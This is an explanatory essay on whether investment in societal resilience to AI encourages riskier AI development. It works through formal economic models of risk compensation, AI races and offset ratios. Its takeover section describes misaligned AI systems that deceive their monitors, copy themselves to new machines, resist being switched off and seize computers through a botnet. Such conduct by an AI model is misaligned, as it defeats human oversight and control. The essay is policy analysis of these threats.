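# Risk compensation and whether resilience investment encourages riskier AI development

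## What societal resilience to AI is, and how protection can change behaviour

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm that AI causes, without changing which AI systems exist. Governments, companies and charities build it through hardening, which means taking concrete protective measures outside the AI systems themselves, such as patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and rehearsing the restart of a power grid. Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk once they feel better protected. Economists and psychologists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly in relation to cars. If a society visibly prepares for harm from AI, developers, governments and the public may accept faster or less careful AI development, and the added danger could cancel out the protection.

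### The path from a new capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to an AI harm into five steps, which help show where hardening acts. Its running example is the theft of files from an arms manufacturer. In the first step, development, a company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent prose. In the second, diffusion, the model reaches users. In the third, use, a criminal has the model write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails, each tailored to one recipient) to the manufacturer's staff. The fourth, initial harm, occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The fifth, impact, is everything that follows. In the example, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die.

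Someone can intervene before each step. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or offer it only through its own servers and cut off customers who abuse it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions, because they change what AI can do or who can access it. They call all interventions later in the chain adaptation, and classify them by the step they act on.

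- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or costlier. The manufacturer hides the names and contact details of its staff, and the state makes punishment credible enough to deter.
- **Defence** takes the use as given and lowers the chance that it succeeds. Staff learn to spot phishing, software flags suspect emails, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
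- **Remedy** takes the break-in as given and limits what follows. The company seeds its servers with false documents. The government makes it less attractive for engineers, whose unwritten know-how the thief still lacks, to go and work for the buyer.

Climate policy has a similar split between mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway. The case for adapting to AI is partly economic. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing; two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can reach any given level of capability, and a regulator has to monitor very small developers to cover them all. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Restrictions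 can also block legitimate uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is unhelpful to students as well as terrorists.

Definitions of resilience vary. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" only for a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include audits of AI systems before release, which are closer to controlling AI than to protecting society from it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) also describes a tension between coping, where a society preserves its existing structure, and transformation, where it changes that structure to become less exposed. For example, a hospital copes with power cuts by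 using backup generators, but it transforms when it redesigns its records so that no single break-in exposes them.

"Holding fixed which AI systems exist" is a sensible assumption because it separates the effect of a vaccine stockpile from the effect of a careful developer, but risk compensation calls it into doubt. Bernardi and colleagues don't keep to it throughout. They say one advantage of adaptation is that it could let developers release model weights openly with less harm, which means better protection would change how AI diffuses. In an appendix they add that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky deployment decisions. Both positions are reasonable, but holding both requires some idea of how much extra risk a given amount of protection will lead to.

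### Four different responses

After her landlord fits sprinklers, a tenant who used to stand over her frying pan might leave it to answer the phone, because she expects the sprinklers to put out a fire. When people take more risks because they feel safer, it is called *risk compensation*.

Her neighbour also leaves his pan unattended, but he does so because his insurer would pay for a new kitchen, even though the insurance makes a fire no less likely. This is *moral hazard*, taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A third tenant cooks as attentively as ever but stops replacing the battery in her smoke alarm because she now considers fire safety the landlord's job. Economists call this *crowding out*, when one party does less safety work because another does more. If the sprinklers have no water supply, any tenant who trusts them and walks away from the stove is acting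 on *false reassurance*. Such sprinklers are symbolic hardening, visible protection that reduces risk little or not at all.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Making the neighbour pay the first part of any claim would make him watch the pan more carefully, but it wouldn't fix dry sprinklers, which need an inspector.

Risk compensation and moral hazard overlap more in AI development than in everyday cases such as driving. A driver who speeds up in a safer car shares the danger of a crash. An AI developer that releases a model earlier because hospitals now have better backups collects the revenue, while much of the remaining danger falls on patients. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only some of the potential consequences of the risks they create. Apparent risk compensation by a developer will therefore usually involve some moral hazard,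 even without any promise of a public bailout.

### The offset ratio

How much protection does the change in behaviour use up? The offset ratio is the share of a protection's expected benefit that riskier behaviour takes away. Let H₀ be the expected harm before the protection, H₁ the expected harm with the protection if everyone went on behaving as before, and H₂ the expected harm once people have adjusted. Then

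offset ratio = (H₂ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₁).

In a hypothetical case, cyberattacks on hospitals cause 100 deaths a year, and backup systems would cut that to 60 if nobody changed their behaviour. The expected benefit is 40 fewer deaths a year.

| Deaths after behaviour adjusts | Offset ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10/40 = 0.25 | Partial offset: 30 of the 40 lives are still saved |
| 100 | 40/40 = 1 | Full offset: the death toll is back where it began |
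| 110 | 50/40 = 1.25 | More than full offset: the protection backfires |

The ratio can also fall below zero. This would happen if hospitals that install backups also became more careful in other ways, and deaths dropped to 50, which is lower than the designers of the protection expected.

The ratio counts only harm, so people may still be better off when a protection is fully offset, if what they did with the extra safety was worthwhile (faster medical research, for example). It also counts only behaviour that the protection caused. If a developer speeds up because a rival did, that doesn't count as offsetting, even if it happens in the same month as a large resilience grant. Calculating the ratio requires an estimate of the expected benefit, which is often missing for AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context. For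 the dry sprinklers, the expected benefit is zero, so the ratio is undefined and every extra fire is a loss.

### Who might respond

AI developers are the most obvious group that might take more risks when society is better protected. A developer could shorten its safety testing, begin its next training run sooner, publish model weights it would otherwise have kept private, or skip the staged release that gives everyone else time to prepare. It could also cut its own work on preventing misuse because a government now screens DNA orders, an effect known as crowding out.

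How much a developer can speed up in response to hardening depends on its restraint, the gap between how fast it would go if safety were no concern and how fast it actually goes. A company already going as fast as it can has no restraint for hardening to erode. Some developers do show restraint, or at least profess it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself and described the company's first voluntary steps. If the internet were well patched, competitors, investors or impatient ministers might question why developers should still wait.

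A government could respond by weakening rules, delaying them or never writing them. Officials might treat a national recovery plan as a substitute for testing models before release, or lose interest in an international agreement on the pace of AI development because the country seems able to withstand the harm. Voters who feel protected may stop pressing for regulation, and users and employers who feel protected may give AI agents access to bank accounts, company networks or industrial controls that they would have withheld a year earlier. Developers, governments and the public also influence each other, since a developer's pace depends in part on what the law permits and what customers will accept.

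### Takeover, and why protection may not reach it

This would matter less if hardening protected against every harm that faster development brings. It may not protect against takeover, in which a misaligned AI system (one whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend) gains control that people cannot take back. People fear this could happen through recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses that term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Each successor might then build the next one faster. If a misaligned goal persisted across generations while capabilities grew faster than people could test them, the result could be a system able to deceive its monitors, copy itself to new machines and resist being switched off.

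Anthropic wrote in June that this point had not arrived. By September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

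Hardening does have some purchase on AI systems that slip human control. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could seize much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Well-patched computers are harder to hijack. But takeover proper strains the whole scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy. Remedy presupposes that somebody is still in a position to put things right, and a takeover is by definition the case where nobody is. Defence would therefore have to hold the first time. (The loss-of-control example that Bernardi and colleagues work through is a different and slower one, in which institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI.)

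*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists further difficulties. Too many things need protection, including weapons, water, food, power plants, and cars that a hacker could turn on pedestrians. Security upgrades take years, and a rapidly improving AI might not leave that much time. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might also invent weapons that no existing defence was designed to stop. The commentary responds to a more hopeful paper from the think tank RAND, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which had already argued that even a superintelligence must obey physics and the limits of computation, so good safeguards could block, delay or expose its moves.

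Delay is useful if people use it to shut the system down, and ordinary resilience may indirectly help them do so. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for preparing society to live through an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure. A government that knows its hospitals can manage without the network for a week will find it easier to order a shutdown. Hardening therefore has some value against takeover, but that value probably shrinks as the gap in ability between the AI and its opponents widens, and faster development widens that gap.

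In a second invented example, the expected loss is 100 units from AI-assisted cyberattacks and 200 from takeover. Hardening cuts the cyber loss to 60 and leaves the takeover loss unchanged. Developers feel reassured and speed up, which raises the takeover loss by a quarter to 250. Someone measuring only cyberattacks would see a drop of 40 and report a success, but the total loss has risen from 300 to 310, an offset ratio of 1.25. Even a one-fifth rise in the takeover loss would have cancelled the whole benefit. If the same hardening also cut the takeover loss by a tenth, to 180, faster development would have to raise that figure by a third to cancel the gain. The result therefore depends on how much hardening reduces the takeover loss and how strongly developers react to it, neither of which has been measured.

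### Three views

People who worry about risk compensation think that protection weakens restraint and so speeds up AI development, possibly enough to increase the total danger. Economists' formal models make this argument precise. Those who would put resilience first think dangerous capabilities will spread whatever any one developer or government does. In their view, society needs the defences that current public and philanthropic programmes have begun to fund, and should accept some offsetting increase in risk-taking. Others expect resilience work to lead to stronger regulation. One reason they give is that managing near-term harms builds knowledge before greater risks arrive, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues. They also expect the agencies and interest groups that grow up around the work to press later for tighter control of AI itself.

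## The case that resilience encourages faster development

A developer that fears a disaster has a reason to hold back, and anything that makes the disaster less likely weakens that reason. People who worry about risk compensation in AI argue that better protection can lead a developer to take so much extra risk that disaster becomes more likely than before, even if the developer judges the danger correctly and would suffer from it as much as anyone. Economists and political scientists have shown how this can happen in several formal models. Nearly all of these models concern work that makes AI systems themselves safer, so they need some adjustment before they apply to resilience measures such as patched software or vaccine stockpiles.

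### One developer without rivals

The economist Philip Trammell published the simplest of these models in 2024. It has one AI developer, which makes one decision. People outside the company do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees how much they have done and chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

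P = e^(−C/S).

C is zero for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a developer at zero may still have useful products. As C rises, the probability of survival, P, falls from one towards zero, but it falls more slowly when S is large. Doubling S lets the developer double C at the same level of risk.

The developer wants to survive, and it also wants a capable system. Trammell gives catastrophe a value of 0 and survival a value of C + k, so the developer's expected payoff is

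P(C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The constant k is how much the people at the company value life without dangerous AI, compared with catastrophe. It is positive if they would rather do without the technology than die from it, as is presumably usual. Trammell measures capability, C, by its benefit to the developer, so C enters the payoff directly. A one-unit increase in C is whatever improvement adds one unit of value.

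How far should the developer go? A little more capability raises the value of survival, C + k, at the proportional rate 1/(C + k). It also lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer gains by pushing on while 1/(C + k) is larger than 1/S, and it stops when they are equal. At that point C + k = S, so

C = S − k.

If S is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative value for C, so the developer stays at zero. Otherwise, substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives P = e^(−1 + k/S). When k is positive, P falls as S grows. The table shows the results for k = 1.

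| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of survival (P) | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 |

A tenfold increase in safety work has lowered the developer's chance of survival from certainty to less than half. In the step from S = 2 to S = 4, survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer had kept C at 1. Because it moves to C = 3, survival drops to 0.47, an offset ratio of about 1.8. The developer still prefers this outcome because its expected payoff has risen at every step.

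Safety work lets a developer add capability at less risk, much as a sale lets a shopper buy more carrots for the same money. The shopper may then buy fewer potatoes if carrots can replace them, and the developer may likewise accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability. If k is positive, C must more than double when S doubles, because C + k has to double and k is fixed. C/S therefore rises and survival falls. If k is zero, C exactly doubles each time S does, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Survival improves as S grows only if k is negative, which means the people at the company think life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

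The protection is still lost if the developer misjudges the danger. A developer that always believed S to be twice its true size would choose C = 2S − k. Survival would be lower at every level of S and would still fall as S rose.

### What happens when capability has a limit

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that more capability is always worth having. In practice, systems cost money to build and run, so at some point a company wouldn't want a bigger one even if it were perfectly safe. Suppose that point is C = 3. The results are the same as before until S reaches 4, when the developer reaches that limit. Beyond that, the developer stops adding capability, so extra safety work reduces the risk. At S = 10 survival is now 0.74 instead of 0.41, and at S = 20 it is 0.86.

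Survival therefore follows a U-shape as protection improves, falling from 1 to 0.47 and then rising again. Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, and crashes would kill fewer people than they do now. Early safety improvements made flying worth the danger, which led to more crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly beyond slightly cheaper tickets.

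The offset can therefore be large only if restraint is large. In the capped example, restraint is the distance between C and 3. A developer at S = 2 has chosen C = 1 and has two units of restraint that new safety work could remove, while a developer already at C = 3 has none. Trammell thinks real limits are softer, so some small response always remains. He took no firm position on AI, but guessed in 2024 that safety worries weren't yet holding developers back very much and might do so later. He also expected most offsets to be partial in practice, in part because people take time to respond, and the protection works in full until they do.

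The effect also depends on which systems the safety work protects most. In the formula, safety work reduces danger more for a very capable system than for a modest one, so it shrinks the added danger of choosing the more capable system. If a safety measure protected only the modest system, the developer would have less reason to move to the powerful one.

### The dangerous valley

In the example so far, the developer loses everything in a catastrophe, and each increase in S leaves it better off. Other people may end up worse off. Suppose the rest of society gets the same benefit from capability but values life without dangerous AI at 10, where the developer values it at 1. Society's expected payoff is 10 at S = 1, when the developer deploys no capability. It drops to 6.7 at S = 2 and 6.1 at S = 4. With capability capped at 3, it recovers to 9.6 at S = 10 and passes its starting value only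 when S exceeds about 11.4. Between 1 and 11.4, the developer gains from deploying, but the rest of society would have been better off if AI had stayed too dangerous to deploy.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this region the "dangerous valley" in its discussion of efforts to align AI systems with their developers' intentions. If alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer holds the system back, because a disaster would hurt the company too. If alignment is very good, the developer deploys the system and little goes wrong. In between, the system is safe enough for deployment to be worthwhile for the company but too dangerous for it to be worthwhile for society, so an alignment project that stops there makes things worse.

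A developer can enter the valley with an accurate idea of the risk, because it collects most of the benefit and other people suffer most of the harm. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem. Others who influence the decision needn't misjudge the risk either, including regulators and members of the public whose disapproval might otherwise have held the company back. There can also be a valley before deployment, when a company decides whether to begin or continue a training run that may itself be dangerous.

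The valley is an awkward argument against protection because, past a certain point, more safety makes society better off. In the example, a society already at S = 4 gains from every further improvement and would lose by stopping. Guest and colleagues don't conclude that people should do less alignment work. They propose licences, because a government's interests may be closer to society's than a company's are, and tighter security around model weights, so that fewer actors can take everyone into the valley. They also recommend hardening society against misuse, which shows that someone can accept the valley argument and still support defences.

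### Adding competitors

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), opens with a puzzle about why a safety discovery might not reduce risk. In this hypothetical case, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government how to do it. A few years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before.

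One explanation comes from a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes. Each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A safety discovery raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But its rival can use the same discovery to offer a better product at the old level of risk, and a company that doesn't do the same will lose the competition. Both companies therefore move along the curve towards higher performance, and they may use up the entire gain in safety.

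Companies stop trading safety for performance at the model's performance boundary, where further improvement costs too much to be worth attempting. This is the same limit as the cap in Trammell's model, and it explains why a small gain in safety can disappear when a large one doesn't. Companies use up all of a small gain moving part of the way to the boundary, while a large gain gets them there with some safety left over. Companies that never cared much about safety are already at the boundary, so even a small gain makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation adds that the boundary can move. If safer methods encourage researchers to invent more powerful technology, companies again trade away some of the safety gain.

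Protection backfires more easily in Trammell's model than in Modeling Cooperation's. For Trammell's developer, a backfire (an offset above 1) is the normal result when k is positive and the limit is far away. Modeling Cooperation considers a backfire very unlikely in a race, because it would require both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. Trammell's survival function builds in the first of these conditions. The more alarming result therefore depends partly on the kind of safety improvement the modeller assumes, and a complete offset is easier to defend than a backfire.

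Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) do find a backfire effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they describe as preliminary. They model two states racing to deploy a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each round. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. Below that, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better (if it has reached level 2), or wait. Winning has a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by an amount they call enmity, which is always less than 1.

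In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, each state has a one-in-four chance of learning more in each round, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of the most capable version, and the states' behaviour changes abruptly when that risk crosses about 20% and again at about 17%. The last column shows the overall risks calculated from their equations with these settings.

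| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable version | About 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most capable version they have from the start | About 17% |
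| 6% | Both deploy the most capable version they have from the start | About 6% |

The technology gets safer with each row of the table. But cutting its risk from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the chance of disaster, because two cautious states then decide to gamble. Cutting the risk from 16% to 6% lowers the chance of disaster, because both states are already gambling, though the race is still slightly more dangerous than it was when the risk kept every state cautious.

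Greater enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it does make safety improvements more likely to help. Bitter rivals will deploy a dangerous technology anyway, so they have little restraint to give up. Rivals who could tolerate losing hold back, so it takes a bigger improvement to leave them safer than they were. Stafford and colleagues find the same rise and fall in overall risk with three or more racers, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. The sharp jumps result partly from the model having only three levels of knowledge. The model also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, which real rivals may not do.

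More recent work on companies supports the same conclusion. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each earn more when their own technology advances and less when their rival's does, while progress by either brings a shared disaster closer. If the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, it would stop provided that its rival stopped too. Their later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that racing is the only equilibrium when disaster risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. Reducing the danger could therefore do more than speed up the firms slightly, because it could remove the fear that made an agreement to slow down possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races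 are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

### When the protection is outside the AI system

Hardening changes the problem in two ways. First, the harm it prevents falls mostly on people other than the developer, such as hospital patients. Better hospital backups therefore give the developer a reason to speed up only to the extent that patients' deaths would have hurt it through lawsuits, lost customers, new laws or its own staff's consciences.

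Trammell's model can show what follows from this, with a small change. Read S as hardening, and let the catastrophe be something a company can outlive. When it happens, the developer loses only a share b of what it had and keeps (1 − b)k. Its expected payoff becomes P(C + k) + (1 − P)(1 − b)k, which rearranges to P(C + bk) plus a constant. That is the old problem with bk in place of k, so the developer now chooses C = S − bk. Keeping k = 1 and the cap at 3, the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe are:

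| Share of the loss the developer bears | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (b = 1) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| A tenth (b = 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The developer that bears a tenth of the loss is far more dangerous at the start. When S rises from 2 to 4, however, the responsible developer takes on so much more risk that the chance of survival falls, with an offset ratio of 1.8. With the irresponsible developer, survival rises from 0.39 to 0.47 and the offset ratio is about 0.64, because that developer was already accepting almost as much danger as it ever would and reaches its limit sooner. The fact that developers bear only part of the loss is therefore mainly a reason to expect recklessness with or without the protection, although people often cite it as a reason to expect compensation. Hardening does the most good around developers who were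 never careful, because the worry about offsets applies most to careful ones.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate how much of the pressure to go fast comes from the desire to win and how much comes from ignoring other people's losses. In the model, three labs compete during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to serve the three labs' joint interest, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

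Labs in this scenario hurry mostly because of the contest to arrive first. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period, about 1.39) by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would together lead a lab to refuse a delay only if it reduced the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The prize for arriving first has to explain the rest. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real danger, but they suggest how hardening could affect a lab's choice of speed. A lab in this model weighs the prize against the hazard that a month's delay would remove.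 If hardening lowers the hazard at every speed, a month's delay removes less of it, and the lab has less reason to wait.

Gan's figures also suggest that a slower pace can reduce risk more than extra safety work. If every racing lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5% in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The slower common pace would lower it to 4.1% without that increase.

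### Two dangers and one pace

The other change is that S protects against the only catastrophe in Trammell's model, whereas hardening probably does much less against AI takeover than against misuse. But a developer sets a single pace of development, and speeding up can increase both dangers.

Suppose that over some period the risk of a catastrophe from misuse is 4% and the risk of takeover is 6%. A large resilience programme halves the misuse risk to 2%. It also makes takeover slightly harder, cutting that risk by a tenth to 5.4%. The total falls from 10% to 7.4%, ignoring the small chance of both happening. Developers then speed up, which raises both remaining risks by the same proportion.

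| | Misuse | Takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| After it, with no change of pace | 2.0% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Faster pace raises both by 11% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| By 20% | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| By 35% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| By 100% | 4.0% | 10.8% | 14.8% |

A rise of about 35% cancels the whole reduction in total risk, since 10 divided by 7.4 is 1.35. A rise of only about 11% cancels the reduction in takeover risk. Between those two figures, total risk is lower than it would be without the programme, but takeover is more likely. At 20%, for instance, the offset ratio is 0.2 for misuse, 0.57 for the total and 1.8 for takeover.

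Adding the risks together treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, but a takeover may be worse because nobody can undo it. If a takeover is five times as bad, resilience lowers the expected loss from 34 units to 29, and a 17% rise in the remaining risks would cancel that gain.

The effect depends largely on which danger was holding the developer back. Suppose a developer speeds up until the risk it cares about returns to its old level. If it cares about takeover, it will let the remaining risks rise by 11%, and the programme will still have cut misuse nearly in half. If it cares about the total, it will let them rise by 35%, and takeover will be more likely than at the start. The outcome is worse if the developer mostly feared misuse, perhaps because a scandal or a lawsuit would follow. It can then let the remaining risks double before misuse is back at 4%, by which point the risk of takeover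 has gone from 6% to 10.8%. Hardening is therefore most likely to backfire when near-term harms are what keep developers careful and faster development also raises a risk that hardening barely reduces.

### The assumptions that carry the result

In the example, going faster raises both risks. That's plausible for takeover, since people have less time to learn how to control each generation of systems before the next arrives, but it need not be true. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger, unfamiliar model from the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The second danger builds up month by month. If it were the only danger, and safety knowledge grew no faster when labs went slower, slowing down would increase the total risk by adding months of exposure. In his baseline, the extra time for safety research outweighs the extra exposure. If safety researchers would learn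 little from the extra time, the offset argument is much less convincing, because a faster pace would do less harm.

The models also assume that developers respond to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, not with how risky the choices were. If real developers behave like that, they will hurry when a rival gets ahead, and hospital backups will have little effect on their decisions.

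It is also uncertain whether developers trade safety against usefulness in the orderly way the models require. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that some do. A company might share its critics' view of the danger but feel forced to deploy because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It will then choose the safety measures that sacrifice the least usefulness, and Trammell's kind of reasoning fits such a company well. Other companies act carefully because regulators, employees or the public push them to. They will try to satisfy those groups, so the true level of danger matters only through what those groups believe about it. For these companies, the effect of hardening on pace depends on whether outsiders relax. The offset could be smaller than in the models if outsiders never notice the hardening, or larger if they notice and overrate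 it.

Redwood Research also describes an opposite effect, in which a developer that becomes more powerful, and so makes faster progress per month of work, may use some of its advantage to improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models subsidies for AI developers, shows that cheaper computing power may make developers safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with the extra computing. Hardening might likewise free a developer's staff from dealing with routine misuse and give them more time for harder problems. They may not use the time that way, given how much Gan's labs gain from arriving first.

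Finally, these models assume the developer can change its pace. If an enforced law fixed the pace, better defences couldn't make the developer go faster, so the offset from that source would be zero. But legislators also decide how much risk to accept, and they too can be in the valley.

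## The case for putting resilience first

In the models above, developers' restraint is valuable and protection might reduce it. People who want resilience at the centre of AI policy think restraint achieves very little, because if one developer holds back, others will reach the same capability within months. They would rather build defences that still work once attackers have that capability. They also welcome the wider use of AI that better protection allows.

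The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

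They think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so the speed at which researchers improve the underlying methods matters much less. If so, risk compensation by a developer, such as speeding up because hospitals have better backups, adds little danger until somebody deploys the new system. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, regulators and cautious customers slow deployment.

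### Restrictions buy months

A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be the main protection against misuse, and that the main defences belong where attacks arrive, in email filters, browsers and laboratories' suppliers. They are just as doubtful about nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights.

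Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries.

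If restrictions delay misuse by only a few months, protective measures can't do much damage by weakening them. Suppose a restriction keeps a new hacking capability from criminals for four months, after which they use it to do 100 units of harm a year. Hardening computer systems would cut that to 70 units a year, but it also reassures ministers, who drop the restriction. Criminals then get the capability four months earlier, but over the first two years they do 140 units of harm instead of about 167.

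| Harm, counted from the day the capability first exists | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | 67 | 467 |
| Restriction and hardening | 47 | 327 |
| Hardening only, because ministers dropped the restriction | 70 | 350 |
| Offset ratio | 1.17 | 0.17 |

In the first year the hardening backfires slightly. Over five years it keeps five-sixths of its expected benefit, because the defences help every year, while the restriction would have helped only once. The example leaves out takeover, and it assumes the defences stay effective as attackers' models improve.

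A head start of a few months can still be useful if defenders use it to patch vulnerabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they regard testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders that head start. They object when governments restrict access and then do little with the time.

### Why tight control can be fragile

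Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions create new dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw will expose them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions would also leave fewer outside researchers with the deep access to models that safety work needs. And they could fail suddenly if someone stole a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

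A government that trusted its restrictions might neglect its defences, which would make the damage worse if the restrictions failed. This reverses the risk-compensation argument, because the false comfort comes from restriction instead of resilience. The reversed argument is about as plausible as the original, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure the size of the effect either.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that defenders can absorb a shock comes from computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because a company can examine its own systems more closely than an intruder can. The US government also once tried to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later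 gave up most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet years were rough, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

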